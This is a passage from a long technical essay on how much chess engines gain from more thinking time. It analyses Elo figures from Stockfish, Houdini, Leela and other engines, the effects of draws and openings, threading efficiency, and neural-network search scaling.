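Between 2,000 and 128,000 nodes, Houdini's corrected gain falls by 36%, so draws don't account for all of the decline there, as they nearly do for Gaviota. After that, the corrected gain nearly levels off. Laskos called it "a bit of mystery" whether the ratio of wins to losses keeps falling or stays constant in longer games. The last four matches had only about 1,000 games each, so combining matches gives a clearer answer. In the seventh to ninth doublings, the side with more nodes won 2,648 games and lost 534, which corresponds to a corrected gain of 278 points. In the tenth to thirteenth, it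 won 1,203 and lost 306, or 238 points. That is 40 points lower, give or take about 27, so the corrected gain probably does keep falling, but only by about 15%, compared with 38% for the ordinary Elo gain.

Results from Stockfish 9 give less support to Muller's objection. In self-play matches run by rebel13.nl, doubling the time gained it 109 Elo at 40 moves in 15 seconds, but only about 49 on average at 40 moves in 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Without the draws, these figures are roughly 282 and 144, so the gain roughly halves either way. The 144 figure is based on 400 games, of which the side with more time lost only about 43, and has a margin of error of around 60 points.

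Leaving out draws can also make a gain look much larger. In mmt (2020), *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11*, Leela Chess Zero played 1,000 games against itself, with one side given 30 seconds plus 1 second a move and the other given half that. The side with more time won 158 games, lost 16 and drew 826. It gained 50 Elo by the usual formula, but 398 if only wins and losses are counted.

I would not take the larger number as the true one, though.

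The side with less time held those 826 draws, so the extra time didn't help in any of them. Even if the ratio of wins to losses stays steady, the moves may not keep improving at a steady rate. If every doubling cut an engine's losing mistakes to a quarter, decisive games would almost vanish after a few doublings. In Houdini's matches, decisive games fell only from 57% to 33% of the total over six doublings. Self-play probably also helps keep the ratio high.

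### Balanced and unbalanced openings

Muller instead suggested starting games from positions on the brink of being won or lost, where even slightly better play should change the result. According to Stockfish's FAQ, top engines of similar strength draw almost 100% of their games from balanced openings at rapid or slower time controls, especially on powerful hardware. Engine testers therefore now routinely use collections of openings that give one side a clear advantage. A popular collection by Stefan Pohl selects positions with an evaluation near 1.0. On Stockfish's current scale, 1.0 means the better side has a 50% chance of winning.

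The measured Elo gap between engines depends heavily on the opening position. In *Real engine ELO* (2026), a TalkChess thread started by Yves De Billoëz, John Kominek compared ten top engines with twelve that were about 160 Elo weaker, using 324 arrangements of the pieces on the back rows. The average gap between the two groups ranged from 84 to 245 points, depending on the arrangement. The normal starting position was the third worst at separating the two groups.

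In an unbalanced opening, however, the side with the advantage often wins whoever is playing it. Testers therefore play each opening twice with colours reversed, and Stockfish's developers treat the two games as a single result. An engine can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from a pair. Their "normalized game pair Elo" is

100 × log10((2 × A + B) / (2 × C + D))

where A is the number of pairs in which the engine scored 2 points, B the number in which it scored 1½, C the number in which it scored 0, and D the number in which it scored ½. Pairs that finish 1–1 drop out. The result is on its own scale, and the ordinary Elo formula can't convert it into an expected score.

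The developers played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 at equal time, with 35,840 pairs of games in each match.

| Time control | Openings | Pairs ending 1–1 | Elo lead of Stockfish 17 | Normalized lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1 | Unbalanced | 18% | 165 | 185 |
| 10+0.1 | Balanced | 45% | 108 | 155 |
| 60+0.6 | Unbalanced | 15% | 164 | 221 |
| 60+0.6 | Balanced | 62% | 72 | 205 |

At 60+0.6, switching from balanced to unbalanced openings more than doubles the Elo lead but raises the normalized lead by only 8%. When both engines get six times as long from balanced openings, the newer version's lead falls by a third in Elo but grows by a third on the normalized measure. This is because Stockfish 14 avoided defeat more often with more time but almost never came out ahead. Stockfish 17 came out ahead in 19,151 pairs and behind in 616 at the faster control, compared with 13,475 ahead and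 131 behind at the slower one.

An opponent's lead is also limited if an engine can always draw from some openings. If half the openings are certain draws, even a perfect opponent can score at most 75%, which is a lead of 191 Elo. If 80% are, the maximum lead is 70 Elo. Kominek encountered this limit when calculating ratings for Stockfish versions that, at high node counts, played only against themselves. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 as the number of nodes grew, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600, although Kominek expected the newer versions to beat the older ones easily in direct play. Starting with version 12, which introduced the neural-network evaluation, Stockfish could reliably draw some of the positions however long its opponent thought, which partly explains why the better versions appeared to gain less from extra time.

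### Retractions and disputes

Such results make general statements about the gain per doubling hard to defend. In November 2020, in the thread on fastgm's test, Laskos gave up making them and explained why even a perfect player's rating is poorly defined. A program with a complete table of every position would never lose, but it might choose among drawing moves without trying to make the game difficult for its opponent. Laskos suggested that it might never beat Stockfish 12 as Black from the normal starting position, while a later, imperfect Stockfish sometimes would. The perfect player could then have the lower rating. A perfect player that was good at setting traps could have a rating with no upper limit.

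The argument resumed in March 2026 over Blass's claim that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. Christopher Whittington replied that an engine has fewer and fewer opportunities per unit of time to switch to a different move, so the potential gain must shrink towards zero. But his reasoning applies to each extra second rather than each doubling.

Blass answered with a hypothetical game in which working out the winner takes 24 hours of calculation. Players who thought for two hours would do no better than those who thought for one, yet both would be far from perfect. So a gain of zero from doubling the thinking time doesn't by itself mean that an engine has mastered a game.

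Blass's claim is too strong as a general statement, though it is plausible for long games from balanced openings on fast hardware, where nearly every game is a draw. Even from balanced openings at 60+0.6, Stockfish 14 gained about 26 Elo against Stockfish 17 per doubling of its thinking time. Blass also guessed that engines would gain more from speed in a version of chess without draws, which is close to conceding Muller's point.

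### Why blitz and rapid lists don't match

De Billoëz had started the thread by pointing out that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on a blitz list and about 3600 on a rapid one, so one of the ratings seemed to be wrong. Kominek replied in *Real engine ELO* that both could be right because the lists are separate pools. Their testers play no games between an engine at blitz speed and one at rapid speed, so nothing fixes the level of one list relative to the other.

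Comparing ratings directly between CCRL's faster and slower lists would be badly misleading. In figures that rebel13.nl collected in 2018, CCRL rated Stockfish 9 at 3491 with 4 minutes for 40 moves and at 3381 with 40 minutes, as if ten times the thinking time had made it 110 points weaker. Leads within a list also tend to shrink as games get longer. Stockfish 9 led Shredder 13 by 220 points on the faster list and by 180 on the slower one. Testers could connect the lists by playing engines with more thinking time against engines with less, but Kominek said that CCRL's testers had shown no interest in doing so.

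### How much of the decline survives

The Stockfish developers' matches allow the most direct check, since they can be scored both in Elo and on the normalized measure. Giving Stockfish 14 four times as long against an unchanged Stockfish 17 gained it less at 60+0.6 than at 10+0.1. The Elo gain was 39% smaller from unbalanced openings and 46% smaller from balanced ones, but the normalized gain was only 15% and 21% smaller. Gaviota and the longer Houdini matches give similar results, with a percentage decline on the normalized measure about 30% to 40% as large as the one in Elo. That proportion is higher in Houdini's fastest matches and in the small Stockfish 9 sample.

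Draws probably account for more than half of the decline in Elo gain at ordinary engine speeds, with the rest being real. If that held for Komodo 9.3, whose gain fell by 65% between the first doubling and the eighth, the real decline would be roughly 20% to 30%. This rough guess is probably too low, because a steady ratio of wins to losses can hide some of the slowdown.

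## Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17: how much time makes up for a weaker program

Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 when the newer version plays at 10+0.1, and about 16 times as much when it plays at 60+0.6. The two versions came out in 2021 and 2024, so these factors show how much extra thinking time makes up for three years of programming. They are equivalent time odds, so the way Elo treats draws doesn't affect them.

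The figures come from *Useful data*, a page of test results on Stockfish's wiki. The developers used the same two speeds and two sets of openings as in the equal-time matches. At each speed, they kept Stockfish 17's time fixed and gave Stockfish 14 one, four, six or eight times as much. They again played 35,840 pairs of games for each of the 16 combinations. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead in ordinary Elo, with a minus sign where Stockfish 14 was ahead.

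| Stockfish 14's time | 10+0.1, unbalanced | 10+0.1, balanced | 60+0.6, unbalanced | 60+0.6, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 108 | 164 | 72 |
| 4 times | 42 | 11 | 88 | 19 |
| 6 times | 7 | −5 | 63 | 12 |
| 8 times | −18 | −15 | 46 | 7 |

With so many games, the sampling error is at most about 1.5 Elo either way. At 10+0.1, Stockfish 14 needs between six and eight times as much time to match Stockfish 17 from unbalanced openings, and between four and six times as much from balanced ones. Interpolating between the neighbouring matches gives 6.5 times for unbalanced openings and 5.3 for balanced ones. When it announced version 17, the Stockfish team told users of version 14 that they could now analyse games at least 6 times faster at roughly the same quality. That figure is about right for very short games but too low for longer ones.

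At 60+0.6, Stockfish 14 still lost to Stockfish 17 when given eight times as much time. From unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 13,822 pairs of games and lost 4,315, about three to one. Its lead from balanced openings was only 7 points because 92% of the pairs finished 1–1, but it won 2,169 of the other pairs and lost 722, a similar ratio.

### Where the factor of 16 comes from

Since the matches stop at eight times the time, the 16 is an extrapolation. It is easiest to derive on the normalized measure, which leaves out pairs that finish 1–1. Going from four to eight times the time cut Stockfish 17's normalized lead from 98 to 50 with unbalanced openings and from 100 to 48 with balanced ones. One more doubling of the same value would bring the lead to about zero. If L4 and L8 are the leads at four and eight times the time, the break-even factor is

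8 × 2^(L8 / (L4 − L8))

This gives 16.5 for unbalanced openings and 15.0 for balanced ones. Ordinary Elo gives 17 and 12.

The formula assumes that the next doubling is worth as much as the last, which is doubtful because gains shrink elsewhere. At 10+0.1, where interpolation gives break-even factors of 6.5 and 5.3, the same method predicts 5.9 and 5.1 using only the matches at equal time and at four times the time. The estimate of 16 may therefore also be slightly too low. If Stockfish 14's gains with unbalanced openings kept shrinking as they had up to that point, it would need about 19 times as much time.

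Limited memory could bias the result the other way. Stockfish 15.1 lost about 12 Elo at 240+2.4 when the developers cut its table of analysed positions from 256 megabytes to 32. If they left Stockfish 14 with 64 megabytes at 480+4.8, it would have had a similar shortage, and the true factor might be 12 or 13. A factor anywhere from 12 to 20 seems possible, but even 12 is about twice the figure at 10+0.1.

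### Why the factor rises with longer games

Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds plays about as well as Stockfish 14 with one minute, and Stockfish 17 with one minute plays about as well as Stockfish 14 with 16 minutes. For the same improvement, Stockfish 17 needs 6 times as much time (2.6 doublings) and Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as much (4 doublings). One doubling therefore improves Stockfish 17 by roughly as much as one and a half doublings improve Stockfish 14.

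From unbalanced openings, Stockfish 14 needs 2.7 doublings of thinking time to equal Stockfish 17 at 10+0.1 and 4 at 60+0.6. This number is D/g, where D is Stockfish 17's normalized lead at equal time and g is Stockfish 14's average gain per doubling on the way to equality. From the shorter games to the longer ones, D rises from 185 points to 221 and g falls from 68 to 55. Each change accounts for about half of the increase in doublings.

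The smaller gain is the same diminishing return seen with Komodo. The wider gap needs another explanation, most likely that Stockfish 17 searches deeper with the same number of nodes. In single searches from the starting position, Stockfish 14 examined 3.4 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 20, 6 times as many to reach 30, and 7 times as many to reach 35. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one position and a nominal depth of 30 doesn't mean equally thorough searches in both versions. But Stockfish 17's advantage does grow with depth, as it should if the newer version is better at choosing which moves to ignore.

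In another test on the wiki, the developers switched off a shortcut in a development version of Stockfish 17 that saves time in its evaluation network without changing the results. The engine became 46% slower and lost 68 Elo at 60+0.6 from unbalanced openings, or about 76 Elo per halving of speed. Under similar conditions, Stockfish 14 gained only 38 Elo per doubling when it got four times as long against Stockfish 17. Self-play usually exaggerates Elo differences, which probably explains some of the gap.

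Tuning may matter too. Stockfish's developers test changes at both 10+0.1 and 60+0.6, so a trick that helps only in the shortest games is less likely to survive. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, raised the general issue and offered prizes for measuring it. Christiano proposed two comparisons between an old and a new engine. In one, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the tester finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old engine was designed for. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computation the old engine needs to compete. This also counts whatever the new engine gains from being adapted to bigger computers.

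The time factor that makes the two Stockfish versions equal depends on which version's speed is changed. If both start at 60+0.6, slowing Stockfish 17 to about a sixth of its speed makes them equal, but Stockfish 14 has to run about 16 times as fast to catch up. *Stockfish Handicap Matches* (Schröder, 2020) gave weaker engines up to 100 times as long as Stockfish 11. One forum member suggested slowing Stockfish down instead, which would allow many more games. Another objected that "The scaling curves up and down aren't the same," and the wiki data support this objection.

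Even at 60+0.6, each side has only 96 seconds for 60 moves, well below what humans call blitz. If another sixfold increase in time raised the factor in the same proportion, Stockfish 14 would need about 40 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it when Stockfish 17 has six minutes plus 3.6 seconds a move. This is a guess from two data points. The factor would be larger against Stockfish 18, the 2026 release, which wins four times as many game pairs against version 17 as it loses.

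### Whether better programs gain less from time

If skill can replace search, a more skilful engine might gain less from extra time. An older test on the wiki seems to confirm this. The developers ran tournaments at 5+0.05 with Stockfish 7 to 15, entering each version twice, once with the normal time and once with 20% more. With unbalanced openings, the extra time added 38 Elo for Stockfish 7 and about 25 for Stockfish 15.

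| Version | Unbalanced openings | Balanced, 3 moves long | Balanced, 8 moves long | Newer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38 | 38 | 33 | 33 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| 9 | 39 | 41 | 37 | 34 |
| 10 | 38 | 39 | 34 | 39 |
| 11 | 41 | 43 | 43 | 34 |
| 12 | 38 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| 13 | 28 | 32 | 25 | 29 |
| 14 | 28 | 29 | 24 | 30 |
| 15 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 32 |

A 20% increase in thinking time is about a quarter of a doubling, so the fall from 38 to 25 Elo corresponds to a fall from about 145 Elo per doubling to about 93. The drop came around versions 12 and 13, just after the developers introduced the neural-network evaluation. Between versions 7 and 11, the bonus didn't fall at all, even though Stockfish became 231 points stronger from unbalanced openings. A better evaluation may leave less for search to find.

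The last column, from a newer test of 20% time odds, makes that conclusion much weaker. The test covers every version from 5 to 17.1, and the bonus barely changes, averaging 34 Elo for versions 5 to 11 and 30 for versions 12 to 17.1. Each figure for the versions in the table has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, compared with 4 to 7 in the older test, but a fall from 38 to 25 should still have been visible by version 17.1, for which the developers played 8,000 games.

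Differences in opponents probably explain much of the disagreement between the older tournaments and the newer test. In the tournaments, Stockfish 15 mostly played versions hundreds of points weaker, which it was beating anyway, and the Elo formula fits such lopsided games poorly. In the newer test, each version apparently played itself, so the scores stayed close to 50%. I would give the newer test more weight, though self-play has its own bias.

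Draws also complicate a wider comparison, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, which covers eleven engines rated from about 2600 to 3700, each playing itself from balanced openings. Going from one second a move to two gained Stockfish 14 only 38 Elo, compared with 88 for Stockfish 11 and 121 for Fruit 2.1, an engine some 1,000 points weaker. When Schröder (2021) announced the experiment in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches*, Larry Kaufman objected that a draw rate above 80% would keep Stockfish's gains small.

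The published scores support Kaufman. Stockfish 14 with two seconds won 133 games and lost 26 against itself with one second, or about five wins for every loss. Fruit's score and draw rate imply fewer than four. Fruit gains more Elo from a doubling when draws are counted, but without them Stockfish gains about 284 points and Fruit about 224. These results are therefore not good evidence that a doubling improves a strong engine's moves less than a weak one's.

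### An old engine on new hardware

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tried Christiano's second test over gaps longer than three years. He first compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same eight years, desktop processors costing under $1,000 became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish.

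Hippke also estimated that the eightfold increase in speed added 189 Elo to Stockfish 3's rating. That is half of the 379-point gap between the versions on the CCRL list, or 30% of the 631 points that Stockfish's developers measured in self-play. Neither share fits well with the factor of 32. An eightfold increase is three doublings and a factor of 32 is five, so if each doubling adds less than the one before, the first three should close more than 60% of the gap. The factor of 32 is the better figure to use because it comes from matches at or near equality.

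The second comparison used Rebel 6.0, a strong commercial engine of the mid-1990s. In a first overnight run, Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that it is stronger but not by how much. Hippke then rented a server and played 1,911 games with about 17.5 million nodes per move. Rebel drew 18 games, all with White, and won none. Hippke put the gap at 941 Elo, with a margin of error of 63, and subtracted that from Stockfish 13's rating of 3630 to get a rating of 2689 for Rebel on a modern machine.

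In 1996 the Swedish rating list rated Rebel 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, where it examined about 90,000 nodes per move. Rebel therefore seems to have gained only 274 points from nearly 200 times the computation, or 36 per doubling. Hippke concluded that hardware accounted for 23% of the gap between the two engines when each ran on a machine of its own time, and software for the other 77%.

That split is uncertain because the 2415 and the 3630 come from different rating pools, so an error of a hundred points or more in the 274 would not be surprising. The Elo formula also probably exaggerates the gap at a score as extreme as 0.5%, as it did in Berg's engine games, and this would make Rebel's gain look too small.

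Slowing Stockfish down gave a clearer result. Stockfish 13, limited to 20,000 nodes per move, played about level with Rebel searching 16 million, or 800 times as many. On Hippke's laptop, Stockfish took 0.026 seconds a move and Rebel took 21. Against Stockfish at full speed, Rebel would have to make up 941 Elo. That would take about 11,000 times the computation at 70 Elo per doubling, and about 70 million times at 36, if Rebel could catch up at all. Nobody could play that match, so any estimate of how much extra time would make up for a 25-year gap in skill depends mostly on the assumed gain per doubling.

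### Eight threads or eight times the time

Extra computation can also run in parallel. In 1,000 games from balanced openings, giving Stockfish eight times as long on one thread (480+4.8 instead of 60+0.6) gained 218 Elo. Giving it eight threads instead of one at 60+0.6 gained 179 Elo in another 1,000 games. The second gain is roughly 82% of the first, with a margin of about 9 percentage points, and the developers call this ratio the efficiency. They found a similar 83% at 10+0.1.

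The eight threads were 82% efficient in Elo, but less efficient in speed. Multiplying the thinking time by eight doubles it three times, and each doubling gained an average of 73 points. At that rate, the 179 points gained from eight threads equal about 2.5 doublings, or a processor 5.5 times as fast. The true figure may be closer to 5, because the first doubling usually gains more than the third. About a third of the eight threads' work was therefore wasted.

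Some waste is hard to avoid because each step of a chess search depends on earlier ones. Once an engine has found a good move, it can reject many alternatives after finding a single strong reply to each. Threads that start together don't yet have each other's results, so some of them examine lines that a single fast thread would have skipped. In Stockfish's method, called lazy SMP, all threads search the same position and exchange results through a shared table, so they inevitably duplicate some work. A single thread running eight times as fast could do the work of all eight by switching between their tasks, but the eight can't reproduce its step-by-step search in the same time.

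In more recent tests, the developers fixed the number of nodes instead of the time and measured how many nodes multiple threads needed to play as well as one. At a budget equivalent to about four minutes plus 2.4 seconds a move, 64 threads needed about twice as many nodes in total as a single thread. They were therefore worth one processor about 32 times as fast, assuming that the hardware ran all 64 at full speed. Efficiency rose as the budget grew. Taking what they call "a leap of faith", the developers extrapolated to the longest engine tournaments and estimated that more than 300 threads could reach an efficiency of 80% or higher.

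Chess suits this kind of cooperation because threads can read each other's results almost immediately and any thread can work on any part of the tree. Even so, Stockfish 14 would need more than 16 threads to match Stockfish 17 on one thread at 60+0.6. In longer games, adding threads comes closer to the effect of speeding up a single thread, but the weaker program needs a larger speedup to match the better one.

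## Neural-network engines: strength without search and strength added by search

A neural-network engine can choose a move without looking ahead, so a tester can measure the network's skill first and then add any amount of search. Stockfish doesn't allow this, because its network only scores positions and the engine has to try moves before it can prefer one. In a 2026 study, search raised a small network's rating by 1,593 Elo. The first 100 positions searched provided half of that gain, and the last tenfold increase in search added 137 Elo.

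### How the network and the search divide the work

Most neural-network engines follow the design of AlphaZero, the self-taught program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. For each position, the network returns a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is the expected result of the game. In policy-only play, the engine runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability.

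Monte Carlo tree search uses the same network many times per move. Each simulation starts from the current position, follows moves through the tree of positions already examined until it reaches a new one, and has the network evaluate it. The search then passes that value back to every move along the path. At each step of the way down, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

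Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, P is the move's policy probability, n is the number of simulations that tried it, N is the number that reached the position, and c is a constant. Suppose N = 100 and c = 1. A move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and 70 simulations scores 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. A move with P = 0.2, Q = 0.05 and 9 simulations scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the search tries that one next, although its average result so far is slightly worse. If the policy favours a move that wins a pawn but the search finds a strong reply, the move's Q falls and later simulations try other moves. At the end, the engine plays the move it tried most often. A simulation takes about one pass through the network, so simulations per move measure thinking much as nodes do for Stockfish.

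Good networks play well even without search. Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, put a Leela Chess Zero network above 2200 with one node per move and around 3000 with 100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level from its policy alone, and reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) puts BT4's policy 270 Elo above that of the project's best network of an older design, although BT4 has fewer parameters and uses less computation per position. Those 270 points are a gain in skill alone, since search contributed nothing to them.

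Absolute ratings for raw networks should be treated with caution, however. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites a network whose rating differs by about 600 points depending on whether it plays humans or engines.

### A network trained in two and a half days

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network of 6.3 million parameters from random weights, using only games against itself. Training ran on one machine with eight graphics cards, rented for $43. The finished network then played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed number of nodes per move. Each match used 50 openings, played once with each colour. The table shows the closest match at each level of search.

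| Simulations per move | Stockfish's nodes per move | Network's score | Network's rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,000 | 44% | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 10,000 | 48% | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 45% | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 52% | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 53% | 3,251 | 41 |

Each rating has a sampling error of about 50 points either way, plus some error from the rating scale. Braun read Stockfish's rating at each node count off a graph by Meloni, who had tied those ratings to that of an older engine. The scale doesn't fit perfectly, since the network with 100 simulations rates 2,456 against the opponent in the table but 2,328 against a weaker one.

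Comparing matches against the same opponent avoids the problem. Against Stockfish at 50,000 nodes, going from 1,000 to 10,000 simulations raised the network's score from 45% to 65%, a gain of about 143 Elo, or 43 per doubling. Against Stockfish at 100,000 nodes, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations raised it from 52% to 70%, a gain of about 133 Elo, or 40 per doubling. The apparent decline from 57 to 41 may therefore come mostly from the scale. The larger decline before that is better supported. In a separate test with one frozen network and one opponent, going from 200 to 1,600 simulations raised the score from 31.8% to 74.8%, or about 107 Elo per doubling.

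The scores also show, without the use of ratings, that a tenfold increase in the network's simulations, from 10,000 to 100,000, was only enough for it to hold its own against a Stockfish with twice as many nodes.

To save time, the engine ran four simulations at once in searches of 10,000 and sixteen at once in searches of 100,000, so some began before the results of others were available. At 1,000 simulations, running sixteen at once instead of four lowered the engine's rating by about 26 Elo, and the loss seems to shrink in longer searches. If the simulations had run one at a time, going from 10,000 to 100,000 might have added 150 or 160 Elo instead of 137, which is still a small gain for ten times the work.

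Braun also trained a much smaller network, with 470,000 parameters, on positions and search results stored during the main run. This distilled network was rated 2,697 with 10,000 simulations and 2,873 with 100,000. It gained 176 points, compared with 137 for the full network, but with 100 games per match, that difference could easily be chance.

The gap between the two networks is much clearer. The small network with 100,000 simulations was about as strong as the full one with 1,000. It scored 73% against Stockfish at 20,000 nodes, where the full network had scored 67%, but it was 52 points behind in the ratings from the closest matches. At 53 Elo per doubling, it would need between 50 and 200 times as many simulations as the full network to play equally well. Its passes are faster, but an earlier copy of almost the same size, about 13 times smaller than its teacher, ran only 2.9 times as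 many simulations in the same time. If that ratio holds here, the small network needs roughly 20 to 70 times as much time to match the full one.

### Where the curve bends

In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) reported gains of about 55 Elo per doubling of simulations, with no sign of saturation. The network had 3.45 million parameters and learned from about 395 million positions evaluated by Stockfish. Its rating was 2,448 without search and 2,734 with 800 simulations. Doubling the simulations four times, to 12,800, raised the rating to 2,780, 2,839, 2,903 and 2,967, gains of 46, 59, 64 and 64 points.

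The ratings have error margins of 76 to 115 points, which are far too wide to show whether the gain is constant. For example, shrinking gains of 80, 66, 50 and 37 points would add up to the same total and stay within every margin.

The two curves also cover different ranges. Between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations, the self-taught network gained 57 Elo per doubling by its closest matches, almost the same as the average of 58 in Alsakka's four steps. Both networks gained more below that range. Against a different set of opponents, Alsakka's network rose from 2,411 with 100 simulations to 2,749 with 800, or 113 per doubling. Its gains therefore also shrink as simulations increase, but the main table starts after that drop and stops at 12,800 simulations, before the range where the other study found its smallest gains.

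Other measurements suggest that a longer test would have found a further decline. In Meloni's test, Leela's curve bends noticeably above 10,000 nodes per move and nearly flattens by 100,000, where the test stopped. Cscuile's *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]* reported in 2018 that an early Leela network gained only 1 to 7 Elo per doubling beyond 400,000 nodes.

The gain from the first simulations is less certain than either curve suggests. Alsakka rated the same network at about 2,150 without search against an earlier set of opponents, so the first 800 simulations added either 286 points or about 600, depending on the opponents. The same kind of rating test once showed a modified search to be as strong as the standard one with a fraction of the computation, but thousands of direct games then showed that it was about 200 Elo weaker when both used the same number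 of simulations.

One likely reason for the bend is that search corrects some of a network's errors better than others. Alsakka distinguishes random errors, which tend to cancel when the search averages many evaluations, from systematic ones, which don't. Suppose a network evaluates a certain kind of blocked position as a win for the side with an extra piece, when it is really a draw. The positions ten moves later are blocked too, so the network evaluates those incorrectly as well, and the search doesn't correct the error. More simulations help only if some line runs far enough to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly.

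Draws probably contribute as well. In the self-play study's closest matches, they rose from 18% of games at 100 simulations to 56% at 100,000.

Meloni found that a better evaluation mattered more in longer searches in Stockfish 13, as expected if systematic errors limit what search can add. With fewer than about 800 nodes per move, the engine's neural-network evaluation was no better than its older handwritten one. At 64 million nodes, the neural-network version was about 100 Elo ahead, and the handwritten version needed 16 times as many nodes to match it. The handwritten version searched nodes about twice as fast, so it needed about 8 times as much time.

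### Chess with hidden pieces

Fog of War chess shows what happens to the gain per doubling when few games are drawn. Players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Obscuro, a 2025 program, lists all the positions consistent with what it has seen, often hundreds of thousands, and samples a few hundred of them. From these it builds a tree of possible continuations and looks for a strategy that an opponent couldn't exploit, which may involve choosing moves at random. It uses Stockfish 14 to evaluate the positions it reaches.

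In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) had Obscuro play itself with one side thinking twice as long as the other. Each match had 10,000 games, so the margin of error is about 6 Elo. The Elo figures below are calculated from the published wins, draws and losses.

| Seconds per move | Score with more time | Draws | Elo gain | Gain without draws |
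|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 56.4% | 9% | 44 | 49 |
| 1/4 against 1/8 | 56.5% | 12% | 45 | 52 |
| 1/2 against 1/4 | 56.7% | 15% | 47 | 56 |
| 1 against 1/2 | 54.0% | 16% | 28 | 33 |
| 2 against 1 | 53.7% | 16% | 26 | 31 |
| 4 against 2 | 52.3% | 15% | 16 | 19 |
| 8 against 4 | 52.4% | 15% | 17 | 20 |
| 16 against 8 | 52.3% | 16% | 16 | 19 |

The Elo gain per doubling falls by nearly two thirds from the first three doublings to the last three, whether or not draws count. Draws cause almost none of the decline here, though they probably cause more than half of the decline in ordinary chess. The gain can therefore shrink even in a game where good players don't usually draw.

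Luck could pull scores towards 50%, though, as draws do. A player who guesses wrong about an unseen piece can lose without having made a mistake, and such guesses may decide many games between two strong players. Obscuro beat the world's top-ranked player by 16 games to 4, but it also lost 3 of 100 games to weaker humans. As play improves, luck may decide a larger share of games.

All eight doublings of thinking time, a 256-fold increase, raised Obscuro's rating by 239 Elo. At five seconds a move, replacing Stockfish's evaluation with a crude one that counts material and visible squares lowered Obscuro's rating by 262 Elo. Removing the rule that limits how often Obscuro randomises its moves lowered its rating by 148 Elo, about as much as it gained from the last six doublings combined.

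How a search chooses what to examine also affects playing strength in ordinary chess. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compared several search rules using the same networks in chess and 9×9 Go. One version of a new rule was strongest in both games at every number of simulations tested.

### Paying with training or with search

Training improves the policy and the value, so a better-trained network needs less search to reach a given strength. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game without draws in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Ten times as much computation in training added about 500 Elo and could replace about 15 times as much computation in search. These figures imply about 150 Elo per doubling of training computation and about 128 per doubling of search computation. *AlphaZero Neural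 Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that the gain from training in Jones's results was the same on boards of different sizes.

Jones also described a toy model with a similar rate. Each player draws strategies at random from the same pool, in proportion to the computation available, and the player with the best one wins. If one player draws m strategies and the other n, the best is equally likely to be any of the m + n, so the odds are m to n. A player with twice the computation therefore wins two thirds of the games, a gain of 120 Elo, and one with ten times the computation gains exactly 400. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this model as a yardstick for language-model agents. The small self-taught chess network gained 469 Elo between 100 and 1,000 simulations, more than the model's 400, but above 1,000 it gained much less than the model predicts.

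The exchange rate in Hex can't hold everywhere, because strength there follows an S-shaped curve as search increases. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) refitted some of the Hex results with a curve that allows for such bends. The data come from networks trained with 64 nodes per move and tested with varying numbers of nodes, so only the search changes. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that Elo in Connect Four and Pentago rises with the logarithm of training computation, provided the network grows with it.

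With 800 simulations, Alsakka's chess network was rated 2,631 after training on about 50 million positions and 2,734 after training on all 395 million. The gain is 103 points, though the paper gives the value of eight times the data as about 90. If the less-trained network gains from search at the same rate as the other, it can make up the difference with three to four times as many simulations, or about 2,800. At the rate from Hex, it would need 11 times as many. Extra training added less strength than in Hex, perhaps because the network stayed the same size, but the ratings have wide margins of error, so the factor of three or four is uncertain too.

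Learning from a position takes roughly as much computation as evaluating three, so training on 345 million more positions takes about as much as a billion evaluations. This is done once, whereas the extra search takes 2,000 evaluations on every move. The totals become equal after about 500,000 moves, or between 8,000 and 9,000 games of 60 moves. Beyond that, the extra training takes less total computation than the extra search. This estimate ignores the computation Stockfish uses to evaluate the training positions, which would raise the break-even point. It also ignores the game clock, which runs during search but not during training.

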